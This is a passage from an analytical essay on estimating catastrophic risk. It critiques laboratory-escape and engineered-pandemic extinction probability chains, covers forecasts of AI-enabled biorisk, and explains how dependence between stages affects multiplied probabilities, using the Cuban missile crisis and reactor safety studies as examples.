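The figure that Klotz and Sylvester borrowed comes from a risk assessment that Congress required before the Department of Homeland Security could build a large laboratory in Manhattan, Kansas, to replace an ageing one on an island off Long Island. The 2010 assessment implied a probability of about 70% that foot-and-mouth virus would escape and cause an infection within 50 years, at a cost of $9 billion to $50 billion. The National Research Council reviewed the assessment for Congress, and according to Government Executive's *Panel* (2010), the reviewers thought that the risks and costs could be significantly higher. The review panel's chairman, Ronald Atlas, called the assessment "an excellent first step" that had not produced a valid overall result.

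The Department's 2012 assessment put the probability at 0.11% over the same 50 years. The annual risk had fallen from 2.4% to 0.0022%, a factor of about 1,100. KMAN's *NBAF assessment* (2012) reports that supporters of the project credited design changes for the drop. A Kansas State University official told KBIA (2012) that the risk would be 0.008% without tornadoes and earthquakes.

On these figures, tornadoes and earthquakes account for more than nine tenths of the risk. This is expected in a model that treats ordinary failures as nearly independent. Multiplying their small probabilities makes an escape through everyday accidents very unlikely, at about one in 600,000 a year, close to Fouchier's figure for Rotterdam. The rest of the risk comes from events that can break several barriers at once. But a tired or badly trained worker can also get past several barriers at once, and such workers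 are more common than tornadoes strong enough to break open a laboratory.

The National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012) called the new assessment a substantial improvement on the old one but rejected its low probabilities. In a passage that Klotz and Sylvester quote, the committee blamed these on unsupported and overly optimistic rates of human error, an underestimate of how much infectious material could escape, and "inappropriate treatment of dependencies, uncertainties, and sensitivities". The report also said the Department might never have considered some of the risks. Committee members were blunter with reporters, and KCUR, a public radio station, quotes the phrase "not trustworthy". The committee did not offer its own probability or judge whether the laboratory was safe enough to build.

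Given the committee's criticism, the true figure could lie anywhere in a range that spans a factor of about a thousand, and there are good reasons to think the lower end is too low. The criticism does not show that the 70% estimate still holds, because better design may well have removed much of the risk.

### Gryphon Scientific's assessment and later work

During the funding pause, the National Institutes of Health hired a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the risks and benefits of the research. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) reports the result as a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year that an accident in the United States would cause a global pandemic. Klotz counted 15 laboratories affected by the pause. If each carried the risk that Lipsitch and Inglesby gave for a laboratory-year, the national total would be 0.15% to 1.5% a year, which is 75 times Gryphon's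 figure at the bottom and 15 times at the top. (Some of the 15 probably did less dangerous work, which would narrow the gap.)

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* extends Gryphon's estimate from the United States to the world. It doubles the figures to include deliberate misuse, which Gryphon considered about as serious a risk as accidents, and multiplies them by four on the assumption that a quarter of the research takes place in the United States. The result is 0.016% to 0.8% a year. The upper figure is still 50 times the lower one because each multiplier is a single value, although neither is known precisely. The factor of four also assumes that laboratories elsewhere are as safe as American ones.

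Klotz reworked Gryphon's numbers for one class of bird flu virus. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *An Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific RA* (2017) puts the probability that an infected worker would start a pandemic at 1.8 in 100,000 for ten laboratories over ten years. The inputs Klotz and Sylvester used in 2014 give 0.2% to 27% for a research programme of the same size, which is 100 to 15,000 times higher, and nearly all of that difference comes from the choice of inputs.

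Two of Gryphon's staff, Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), later called for basic research into how laboratory accidents happen in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*. A later review, *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, describes the risk from laboratory accidents as "clear but small". In *Measures to strengthen international biosafety and biosecurity practices*, an international group of experts wants funders and journals to enforce a formal reporting standard for pathogen research. Better reporting could at least establish how often workers become infected. Klotz and Sylvester had asked the CDC how many of the registered laboratories operated at level 3, which would have corrected the denominator of the 0.2%, but the agency had not provided the number by the time they published.

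## From engineered pandemic to human extinction

The laboratory estimates end with a number of deaths. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie went a stage further and estimated how likely biological weapons and dangerous research are to cause human extinction. There are no past cases to count, so they tried three methods, and they described all three results as initial guesses. They needed only an order of magnitude to compare the cost of preventing extinction with the cost of preventing smaller attacks.

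### Three models and their arithmetic

The first model is an informal survey from a 2008 conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risk. The median participant gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100, and a 0.05% chance that a natural one would. Millett and Snyder-Beattie list these figures in their results as a range of 0.05% to 2% a century. But the lower figure is for natural pandemics, so the survey provides only a single estimate for engineered ones, 2%, with no range.

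The second model starts from Gryphon Scientific's estimate of laboratory accidents. Adding deliberate misuse and foreign laboratories gives a 0.016% to 0.8% chance of a pandemic each year. Millett and Snyder-Beattie multiply this by 1 in 10,000, their figure for the chance that such a pandemic ends in extinction or the permanent collapse of civilisation. The resulting existential risk is 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ to 8 × 10⁻⁷ a year.

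The third model uses a power law, a rule under which large events become rarer at a steady rate as their size grows:

share of attacks that kill more than x people = x^(−a)

Earlier studies of terrorism with chemical and biological weapons put the exponent a at about 0.5, so each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack about three times rarer. The share of attacks that kill more than 5 billion people is then (5 × 10⁹)^(−0.5), or 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume one attack a year and a 10% chance that more than 5 billion deaths eventually lead to extinction, which gives an extinction risk of 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ a year. For wars, a is 0.41 and the share is about 10⁻⁴. They assume a new war every two years, a 10% chance that biological weapons are what makes such a war so deadly, and the same 10% chance of extinction, which gives a risk of 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year.

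All these products are correct as printed. The next table converts them to chances in a million per century.

| Model | Published range | What the two ends are |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | 500 to 20,000 | Natural pandemics; engineered pandemics |
| Laboratory chain | 1.6 to 80 | Low and high accident rates |
| Power law | 50 to 140 | Wars; terrorist attacks |

Only the laboratory chain has a range in the usual sense. Wars and terrorist attacks are separate routes to extinction, so their probabilities should be added. The sum is 190 in a million per century, above the top of the published range.

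The power law also fits the record of small attacks badly. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite a list of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014. According to the formula, about 19 of them should have killed more than five people, but only the 2001 anthrax letters killed anyone, and they killed five. The formula covers only attacks with at least one victim, while many of the recorded incidents were hoaxes, threats or failures. Counting only the fatal incident makes the rate of attacks 42 times lower and reduces the terrorism result from 140 to about 3 in a million per century. The reduction is smaller if injured people count as victims. Changing the exponent a from 0.5 to 0.4 or 0.6 changes the result about ninefold, because the formula extrapolates from attacks with at most thousands of casualties to one with 5 billion.

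### One assumed number for the last stage

The top of the laboratory chain's range is still 50 times the bottom, because the 1 in 10,000 is also a single value. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call it "somewhat arbitrary" and "excessively conservative", meaning that it is probably too low, and they offer no data for it. The 10% in the power-law model is also an unsupported assumption.

The next table, again in chances in a million per century, changes only the last number in each model.

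| | 100 times lower | As published | 100 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory chain | 0.016 to 0.8 | 1.6 to 80 | 160 to 8,000 |
| Terrorist attacks | 1.4 | 140 | 1,400 |
| Wars | 0.5 | 50 | 500 |

In the bottom two rows, the last number can rise only tenfold, from 10% to 100%. The laboratory chain's range is now 0.016 to 8,000, so the top is 500,000 times the bottom instead of 50 times.

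The third model implies a factor of about a hundred. Gryphon estimated that an escaped wild flu strain could kill between 4 million and 80 million people. Under the power law for terrorism, 3% to 13% of events that large kill more than 5 billion. A tenth of those end in extinction, so the chance of extinction is 0.3% to 1.3%, or roughly 30 to 130 times the 1 in 10,000. Nobody has shown that laboratory escapes follow a law fitted to terrorist attacks, but the same two analysts used both numbers in one article.

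Some arguments also support a lower probability. To cause extinction, a disease would have to reach remote populations, overcome rare genetic resistance, and evade detection and treatment. Pathogens also often face an evolutionary trade-off between deadliness and ability to spread. In support of a higher probability, Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite peoples in North America who met several European diseases at once without immunity, such as the Western Abenaki, who lost 98% of their population. A reader could accept all of these arguments and still choose almost any small probability.

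The choice matters less for Millett and Snyder-Beattie's purpose. They count all future generations, so extinction would lose about 10¹⁶ years of life. At the low end of the laboratory chain's range, preventing extinction costs $1,600 per year of life saved, compared with at least $250,000 for preventing attacks that kill tens of thousands. Making the last number in the chain a hundred times smaller raises the $1,600 to $160,000, so preventing extinction would still cost less per year of life saved, though by a much smaller margin.

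### Three answers as a range

The results for engineered pandemics range from 1.6 to 20,000 in a million per century, a factor of about 12,500. This range covers a set of scenarios, as in the steam-explosion analysis for reactors.

Combining the three models into a single probability requires weighting them. With equal weights, the average is about 0.7% a century, and nearly all of it comes from the survey, the model that Millett and Snyder-Beattie trust least. They describe its answers as probably "highly subjective and unreliable". The survey contributes more than the other two models together unless its weight is below about 1%.

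The span also leaves out some of the uncertainty. The two lower results rest on historical data, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie concede that such data miss the main source of future risk, which is technology that would give many people access to advanced biological weapons. Better vaccines and surveillance could lower the risk. They think their estimates could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. The partial agreement between the two lower models is weak evidence, because the same two people chose the last number in both. If they misjudged how well humanity would survive a terrible pandemic, both results are wrong in the same direction.

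### Origin, scaling and endgame

The assumed last numbers cover several steps at once. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, separate those steps by asking how a catastrophe starts, how it becomes global and how it reaches everyone. They call the three phases origin, scaling and endgame, and match each with a defence: prevention, response and resilience. The probability of extinction from a given risk is then

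p = c × g × e

Here c is the probability that the risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that this catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the probability that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. Multiplying the three to get p is an application of the chain rule. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that halving any one factor halves p. By the same arithmetic, a hundredfold error in e changes p by as much as a hundredfold error in c.

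In these terms, the 10% in the power-law model is a value for e, since it is the probability of extinction given 5 billion deaths. The 1 in 10,000 is the probability of extinction given any global pandemic, even a mild one, so it also covers part of the scaling phase.

An engineered pandemic could lead to extinction by two routes. It could kill everyone directly, which would require it to reach isolated peoples, submarine crews and people in shelters. Or it could cause civilisation to collapse, after which the survivors never rebuild it and a later disaster kills them. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues regard the likelihood of such a permanent collapse as an open question. Evidence about one route is of little use in estimating the other, and a single number for e doesn't show which route the analyst had in mind.

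Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say they did not consider interactions between the defences in their calculation. They do discuss conditions they call risk factors, which weaken several defences without themselves threatening extinction, such as a regional war that hinders international cooperation. Their example of a compound disaster is the deadliest accident in aviation, in which two airliners collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had forced flights to divert, and the crowding prevented planes from using separate routes for taxiing and take-off.

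An invented example shows how much a shared cause can matter. Suppose that each of the three defences fails 10% of the time in peace and 50% of the time during a war between great powers, and that such a war is under way a tenth of the time. Each defence then fails 14% of the time on average, and multiplying the three averages gives 0.14³, or 0.27%. The correct probability that all three fail is 0.9 × 0.1³ + 0.1 × 0.5³, or 1.34%, which is five times as high, and more than nine tenths of it comes from wartime. The formula gives the right answer if the analyst revises the chance of war after each failure. That chance rises from 10% to 36% once prevention has failed, and to 74% once response has failed too, which raises g from 14% to 24% and e from 14% to 39%.

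Intent is another shared cause, because someone who wants to kill everyone can plan against all three defences. Millett and Snyder-Beattie expect an extinction-level pathogen to be designed to overcome medical countermeasures, so they assume that better health systems would cut deaths from ordinary attacks by 20% but the risk of extinction by only 1%. Yet their laboratory chain applies the same 1 in 10,000 to accidents and to deliberate misuse. If the figure were 1 in 100,000 for accidents and 1 in 1,000 for misuse, and the two were equally common, the average would be about 1 in 2,000, and misuse would account for 99% of the risk.

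### Objections and replies

The philosopher David Thorstad disputes such estimates in a series of blog posts, *Exaggerating the risks*. He reports that leading figures in effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from biological causes by 2100 at 1.0% to 3.3%. His case is partly about the burden of proof. Many specialists in biosecurity and public health doubt that the near-term risk is high, and he argues that the movement's initial arguments, including those of Millett and Snyder-Beattie, do not overcome that doubt. Critics have replied that he documented doubt among a few groups of experts, not among most experts.

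The arithmetic supports Thorstad on the narrower point. The two models built on data give a risk of at most 0.02% a century, so only the survey comes close to 1.0% to 3.3%. The low results don't refute the higher figures, though, because they depend on the last number in each calculation, which nobody has measured.

His other objection, in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023), is that calculations of the value of prevention often ignore background risk, the chance that humanity dies out later from something else. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that without the catastrophe 10 billion people would be alive at any time for the next 1.6 million years. But if the survey's estimate of 2% a century were right and the risk stayed constant, humanity could expect to last only about 5,000 years, and preventing an extinction would be about 320 times less valuable.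 An analyst therefore can't choose the probability and the length of the future separately, because a risk that high is compatible with such a long future only if it later falls. It may well fall, and even a one in ten chance that it soon drops close to zero would raise humanity's expected future to about 160,000 years.

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed 67 published claims in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*. They class the power law, the laboratory chain, Hellman's chain, and Lipsitch and Inglesby's chain as toy models, which they rate low for rigour, handling of uncertainty and usefulness, and high only for ease of use. Surveys do a little better on rigour, but people who answer at a conference may influence one another. Beard and colleagues also quote the organisers of the 2008 survey, who warned of unpacking bias,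 a tendency to judge an event more likely when its possible causes are spelled out.

Beard and colleagues add that multiplying uncertainty ranges overstates the uncertainty, which is true when the endpoints are multiplied and the errors are independent. The laboratory chain understates it, because its least certain input has no range. Beard and colleagues prefer Bayesian networks, which can represent dependence between parts of a system, but they caution that when evidence is sparse the results depend heavily on the probabilities the modeller starts with. A Bayesian network for extinction would still need a value for e.

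Seth Baum, who had worked on the false-alarm model of nuclear war, wrote a reply and summarised it on the website of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI). In GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (2020), he stresses that the probability of catastrophe depends on how severe an event must be to count as one. Beard and colleagues set the threshold at the collapse of civilisation, while others set it at extinction. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's three models differ in the same way, since the survey question was about extinction, while the laboratory chain includes permanent collapse.

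Baum also noted that the methods Beard and colleagues rated best were the hardest to use, and he questioned whether analysts always need a number. An action that reduces a risk and has no downside is worth taking whatever the size of the risk. This argument applies better to cheap precautions than to Millett and Snyder-Beattie's question of how to divide a budget.

Beard and colleagues agreed with most of this in *Existential Risk Assessment*, but they wanted more thought about easy improvements in how researchers choose and apply methods. They had already noted in their review that a few hours of training can teach most people to state their uncertainty reliably. The 1 in 10,000 estimate has no range, and adding one would have been even easier than such training.

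### New evidence about one stage

Evidence about the early stages is easier to get, and some comes from recent studies of artificial intelligence and deliberate or accidental epidemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) asked 46 experts and 22 top forecasters to estimate the probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that probability would change with the abilities of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind AI chatbots.

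| Condition | Median expert's probability for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| An LLM matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a flu virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and screening of orders for synthetic genetic material | 0.4% |

The Forecasting Research Institute and a partner organisation found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached the test result by April 2025, though most participants had expected this only after 2030. If the rest of the chain stayed the same, replacing 0.3% with 1.5% would make extinction by this route five times as likely.

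That step is uncertain because experts who thought the result was years away may have pictured an AI system that was also far better in other ways. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe a different panel of 77, recruited after o3's result. Its median was again 0.3%, and the middle half of answers ran from 0.005% to 1%. The definition was slightly wider this time and included $1 trillion in damage.

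The panel also predicted the outcome of a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks, some with LLMs and some with only the internet. The median forecast was that 27% of the LLM group and 12% of the internet group would complete the three main tasks. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After 65 panel members learned the results, 26 lowered their forecast of an epidemic, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasts also moved closer together, but participants had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial results, so the narrower spread may not reflect better knowledge.

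Parry and colleagues then asked forecasters about a hypothetical repeat of the trial with newer models. If 25% of the LLM group succeeded and 5% of the internet group, the median forecast rose to 0.7%. In a single chain, making one stage five times likelier would have multiplied the total by five, to 1.5%. The smaller rise makes sense if novices are only one route to an epidemic, alongside accidents, skilled attackers and states. If a share s of the risk grows in proportion to novices' success rate, the total is multiplied by 1 + 4s, and 0.7% corresponds to a share of about one third. A success rate of 50% gave a forecast of 1.3%, or a share of 37%. These are medians, so they need not reflect any one forecaster's reasoning, but they suggest how far a single trial should move the total.

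A model limited to lone attackers puts more weight on this stage. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that the annual probability of an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI made an extra 10% of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza and helped them plan attacks. An online summary, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, gives a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. The expected extra deaths differ less, at 12,000 a year in the paper and about 10,000 in the summary, because the paper's figures imply 1.4 million deaths per epidemic and the summary's imply 2 million.

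The estimates for the early stages are close. With one attack a year, the power law of Millett and Snyder-Beattie implies a 0.32% annual chance of an attack that kills more than 100,000 people, almost the same as the panels' 0.3% for epidemics from accidents and attacks together. The match may be a coincidence, because the formula fits small attacks badly. But it means that the disagreement about extinction comes from the stages after the first 100,000 deaths. At 0.3% a year, about one such epidemic in 15 would have to end in extinction to produce the survey's 2% a century. Under the power law and the assumed 10%, about one in 2,200 would. Laboratory trials with novices can't show which figure is closer to the truth.

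## How dependence between stages changes the range

The probability of the whole chain depends on how the stages are related as well as on their separate probabilities. If two stages each have a probability of 0.3, the probability of both can be anything from 0 to 0.3. Multiplying gives 0.09, which is right if the stages are independent.

### Limits on the probability of a chain

Ferson (1996), in *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, takes these limits from inequalities that the mathematician Maurice Fréchet published in 1935. For n events whose unconditional probabilities are known, they are:

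max(0, sum of the probabilities − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all n events) ≤ smallest of the probabilities

The upper limit holds because the events cannot all happen more often than the least likely one does. The lower limit comes from adding the probabilities that each event fails to happen. If five events each have a probability of 0.9, each fails to happen 10% of the time. If no two failures ever coincide, at least one event fails 50% of the time. Any overlap lowers that figure, so all five happen together at least half the time. The probability that all five happen is therefore between 0.5 and 0.9, and it is 0.59 if they are independent.

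When two stages each have a small probability, the probability that both occur can be as low as zero or as high as the smaller of the two, and their product can be far below that upper limit. Fouchier reduced the chance that an infection would spread by a factor of 100 for vaccination and treatment, and by another factor of 100 for quarantine. If each measure alone lets one infection in 100 through, the two together could let through anything from none to one in 100. Fouchier's product, one in 10,000, is a hundredth of the upper limit.

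The probability of at least one event must also lie between two limits, the largest of the separate probabilities and their sum. For Klotz and Sylvester's hundred laboratory-years, at 0.2% each, the probability of at least one escape could therefore be anywhere from 0.2% to 20%. Their figure of 18% assumes independence. If the laboratory-years are in fact dependent, the true probability could be far lower, but at most about two percentage points higher.

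### A hidden common cause

The limits assume nothing about why the stages are related. An analyst who knows the reason can do much better. Suppose that half of all crises are severe and half are mild, and that nobody can tell in advance which kind a crisis is. In a severe crisis, each of two steps towards war has a probability of 0.5, and in a mild one 0.1. The numbers are those of the hawkish and the cautious president, so the probability of both steps is again 0.13 instead of 0.09:

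0.5 × 0.5² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.125 + 0.005 = 0.13

A crisis's severity affects both steps, but neither step affects the other. A crisis that has passed the first step is probably severe, so the correct probability for the second step is again 0.43, not 0.3.

An analyst can avoid estimating the 0.43 by using an event tree, a diagram that branches at each uncertain event. The National Academies point out that the events don't have to be in chronological order, so the analyst can split the tree by severity first, multiply the probabilities within each branch and add the results.

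An American invasion of Cuba was one possible common cause in October 1962. Hellman's handout, *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, describes the pressure on Kennedy to order one. The commandant of the Marine Corps told him, "You'll have to invade the place", and three days later Senator William Fulbright argued that an invasion was less risky than a blockade. The Soviet defence ministry had drafted an order that would have let its commander in Cuba use battlefield nuclear weapons if the Americans invaded and he lost contact with Moscow. The order lacked one of its two signatures, but Hellman thinks the commander could almost certainly have used the weapons anyway.

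An invasion of Cuba would have made nuclear use much more likely. It would probably also have made escalation more likely, since the first victims might have been thousands of American troops. Without an invasion, both steps were less likely. Averaging over the two possibilities at each step and then multiplying the averages would therefore understate the risk.

The false-alarm model has separate branches for calm and crisis partly because of the American warning system's rules. According to Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command whom Barrett and colleagues quote, NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, which included the current level of tension. Any two of the three were enough for high confidence that an attack was under way. In a severe crisis the intelligence already indicated an attack, so a false signal from one faulty sensor could be enough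 to reach high confidence. Because NORAD feared sabotage, it would also treat an unexplained sensor outage during a crisis as a sign of attack.

Dependence can also make the product too high. A cautious government with poorly disciplined forces may often start fighting by accident but rarely escalate, while a reckless government with disciplined forces may rarely start fighting by accident but escalate readily. If the probabilities of accidental fighting and of escalation are 0.5 and 0.1 for the cautious government and 0.1 and 0.5 for the reckless one, and the two are equally likely to be involved, the correct probability of escalation once fighting has started is 0.17, not the average of 0.3.

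### Errors that the stages share

Now suppose that all crises are alike but nobody knows how dangerous they are. Each step has a probability of 0.5 under one theory of how leaders behave and 0.1 under a rival theory, and the two theories are equally likely to be right. The probability that the next crisis passes both steps is again 0.13. In the long run, though, the share of crises that pass both steps is either 25% or 1%, depending on which theory is right, rather than the 13% expected from a mixture of severe and mild crises. The uncertainty range therefore has to include both 25% and 1%.

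Ferson reports that some risk analysts think it makes no sense to average theories that exclude each other, while others would weight each theory by the evidence for it. Averaging is right for someone who needs one probability for the next crisis, but the average doesn't show how wrong that probability might be.

Hellman's chain shows how a shared error affects the range. If his crisis rate stays at 2% a year, and the probabilities of nuclear use and of escalation to full-scale war are each distributed uniformly on a logarithmic scale between 10% and 50%, the risk of full-scale war is between 0.02% and 0.5% a year. These outer bounds stay the same however the errors in the two probabilities are related, but the 90% range depends on that relation.

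| Errors in the two judged stages | 90% range, a year | Top divided by bottom | Mean, a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.033% to 0.30% | 9 | 0.12% |
| An even chance of being independent or fully correlated | 0.026% to 0.38% | 14 | 0.14% |
| Fully correlated | 0.023% to 0.43% | 18 | 0.15% |
| Exactly opposed | 0.1% only | 1 | 0.10% |

To check the ends of these ranges, let each stage's position between its limits run from 0 to 1 on the logarithmic scale. If the positions are independent, the chance that their sum is below a small value s is s²/2, which equals 5% when s is 0.316. The bottom of the range is therefore 0.02% × 5^0.316, or 0.033%. If the errors are fully correlated, the positions are always equal, and both are 0.05 at the 5th percentile. Their sum is 0.1, so the bottom is 0.02% × 5^0.1, or 0.023%.

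The median is 0.1% in every row, but the mean rises with the correlation, although the distribution of each stage stays the same. The reason is a general rule for products:

mean of X × Y = (mean of X) × (mean of Y) + covariance of X and Y

The covariance is positive when X and Y tend to be high together and low together. Pairing high values with high values raises the mean of the product more than pairing low values with low values reduces it. The formula for the mean of a sum has no covariance term, so positive correlation between separate routes to war widens the range of their total probability without changing its mean.

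An analyst who works with single numbers can allow for the shared error by asking what the first use of a nuclear weapon would show about the people in charge. Each judged stage in the recalculation has a mean of 25%. If the errors are fully correlated, learning that a weapon had been used would raise the estimated probability of escalation from 25% to 30%. Multiplying 2% by 25% and 30% then gives the higher mean, 0.15%.

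The errors in the two judged stages, nuclear use and escalation, could plausibly be exactly opposed. If Kennedy's odds referred to full-scale war, they apply to the two stages together. An analyst who trusts those odds and gives a higher probability of nuclear use must then give a lower probability of escalation, so the two errors cancel out.

### Why percentiles do not multiply

Multiplying the 5th percentiles of the stages gives the 5th percentile of the product only if the stages' errors are fully correlated. In the recalculation, each judged stage has a 5th percentile of 10.8%, so this method gives 2% × 10.8% × 10.8%, or 0.023%. If the errors are independent, both judged stages fall below 10.8% in only one of 400 draws. The product falls below 0.023% in one of 200, because a very low value for one stage can offset a value slightly above 10.8% for the other. With independent errors, multiplying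 the 5th percentiles together and the 95th percentiles together therefore gives a range that contains 99% of the results, rather than the intended 90%.

If the stages are independent, multiplying the low ends of their 90% ranges together, and the high ends together, gives a range that is wider than a 90% range for the product. The more stages there are, the more of the distribution it contains. For equally uncertain lognormal stages, it contains 99.6% with three stages and 99.98% with five. A reader who takes it for a 90% range will think the estimate is more uncertain than its inputs imply.

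Adding an uncertain stage widens the range only slightly if the stages' errors are independent, but much more if they share a cause. Hellman allowed that one could argue for a crisis rate of 1% or 4% a year. If the rate also varies between those values and the errors are independent, the 90% range becomes 0.028% to 0.36%, and the ratio of its top to its bottom rises from 9 to 13. If one misjudgement affects all three stages, the range becomes 0.013% to 0.79%, and the ratio rises from 18 to 63. The assumption of independence therefore matters more when a chain is split into more steps.

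### The same problem in reactor studies

Apostolakis and Kaplan described this problem for reactor studies in 1981 in *Pitfalls in risk calculations*. Reactor analysts call it the state-of-knowledge correlation. It arises because they estimate the failure rates of identical parts from the same data, so if the data are misleading, the estimates for all the parts are wrong in the same direction.

Suppose an accident requires two valves of the same make to fail. The analyst's distribution for that make's failure probability is lognormal, with a median of 1 in 1,000 and a 90% range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. The mean probability of a double failure is 7 in a million if a simulation draws a separate value for each valve, and 50 in a million if it uses the same value for both. Analysts usually discard combinations of failures with very low calculated probabilities, so an analyst who neglects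 the correlation may drop the double failure from the model.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission now expects plant owners either to include this effect in their calculations or to justify treating it as negligible. According to its guidance, an interval alone is poorly suited to such a calculation, which needs a probability distribution for the input. Hellman published intervals without distributions, so the recalculation above had to assume distributions for them.

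Wilson and Hunt (2000) dispute this correction. They argue that treating parts as correlated because their failure rates come from one distribution gives an overly conservative answer, and that assuming no correlation is more realistic and still overestimates the failure frequency.

If the distribution describes how individual valves differ, the simulation should draw a separate rate for each valve, but if it describes ignorance about a single rate that all the valves share, the simulation must use one value for all of them. Hellman's range of 10% to 50% describes ignorance, since he had no collection of similar crises in which to measure variation. The objection is therefore weak for his chain, although two different stages, unlike two identical valves, need not share all of their error.

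Many reactor analysts also set a fixed minimum for the combined probability of several human errors, because multiplying the small individual probabilities can make a crew look almost infallible. Fouchier set no such minimum, although his laboratory's barriers depend on people too.

### What a simulation can hide

Analysts often don't know how their inputs are related, and according to Ferson many assume independence, sometimes without mentioning it. He gives the example of two lognormal quantities, A with a median of 2 and B with a median of 5. A simulation with independent draws gives a 6.5% probability that their product exceeds 14. But nothing in the problem implies independence, and without that assumption the probability can be anything from zero to 25%.

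Full correlation between A and B gives about 13%, so it is not the worst case. The same is true of Hellman's chain, where the risk exceeds 0.30% a year in 5% of draws if the errors are independent, in 16% if they are fully correlated, and in at most 32% under any form of dependence. The 32% occurs when high values of the two stages coincide, but the very highest values of one are paired with less high values of the other. The product is then just above 0.30% in all those draws, instead of far above it in a few. Under the least favourable dependence, the 95th percentile could be as high as 0.46%.

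Ferson shows that running a simulation with every correlation coefficient from −1 to +1, which some analysts do to try to cover all the possibilities, can miss part of the range because the coefficient measures only one limited kind of association. Two quantities can have zero correlation and still depend on each other.

The dependence pattern that produces the 32% seems contrived for a war. If an analyst misjudges how leaders behave, the errors in the stage estimates will probably rise and fall together, so full correlation is a reasonable extreme. The wider limits are useful mainly for checking how much a result depends on assuming independence.

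Ferson also objects to choosing a distribution when only the limits are known. He asked a mailing list of risk analysts about the product of A and B, given only that A is between 0.2 and 0.4 and B is between 0.3 and 0.5. About two thirds of the 55 who replied multiplied the limits and got a range of 0.06 to 0.2. Almost a third wanted a probabilistic method, usually a simulation with uniform distributions. Such a simulation makes products near the ends of the range look unlikely, though nothing in the problem supports that.

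By that standard, the narrowing of Hellman's range from 0.02%–0.5% to 0.033%–0.30% is unjustified, because it comes entirely from assuming a distribution shape and independent errors. But Ferson bases his argument on the view that probabilities are frequencies, and he allows that a uniform distribution may be reasonable for a single unknown number. Each stage probability that Hellman estimated by judgment is such a number, so someone who treats probabilities as degrees of belief can accept the assumed shape. She still needs a reason to assume independence, because it is a definite belief about how the errors are related.

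Ferson and Long, in *Conservative Uncertainty Propagation in Environmental Risk Assessments* (1995), regard worst-case calculations as strongly biased towards high risks, and simulations without information about correlations as liable to be too optimistic. They recommend calculating bounds on the whole distribution of the result without assuming anything about dependence. In 1996 there was still no way to get the narrowest possible bounds from partial knowledge of dependence, such as a known correlation. A later report by Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, reviews methods for simulating a given dependence and for calculating bounds under it.

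Independent draws also give the wrong range when an analyst works backwards from a total. Suppose she knows the distribution for the product of the two judged stages in Hellman's chain, and the distribution for one of them, nuclear use. She divides the first by the second to recover the probability of escalation, which should run from 10% to 50%. If she draws from the two distributions independently, the results run from 2% to 250%, and about 3% of them are above 100%. The draws cannot be independent, because the probability of nuclear use is a factor in the total. Hu and colleagues worked back from an overall probability of nuclear use to its causes, and they would face this problem if they replaced their single values with ranges.

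### The published estimates compared

The next table compares the main estimates of nuclear war and engineered pandemics. The last column gives the likely effect of the omissions on the published result.

| Estimate | How the range was made | Dependence modelled | Dependence ignored | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hellman, 2008 | Multiplying the ends | Each stage conditional on the earlier ones | Shared misjudgement of leaders | None at the ends, but a mean from independent draws would be too low |
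| Barrett and colleagues | Simulation with independent draws | Separate branches for calm and crisis | Shared errors about officers and leaders | Range too narrow, mean too low |
| Carnegie workshops | Spread of the participants' own products | Each person's answers kept together | Unstated facts that affect several steps, such as who is president | Individual totals too low |
| Samotsvety, March 2022 | Lowest to highest answer after trimming | Each stage conditional on the earlier ones | The same person's high or low answers at several stages | Range too narrow |
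| Lipsitch and Inglesby | Multiplying the ends | Spread conditional on infection | Traits that affect both spread and deadliness | Mean could be too high or too low |
| Fouchier | One range from simple models, single values for the rest | Little between barriers | Human error that defeats several barriers | Risk far too low |
| Klotz and Sylvester | Low and high inputs | None between laboratories | Shared procedures and training | Risk too high |
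| Millett and Snyder-Beattie's laboratory chain | Multiplying the ends, with one value for the last stage | None between accident rates and extinction | Intent, and the general state of public health | Range much too narrow |

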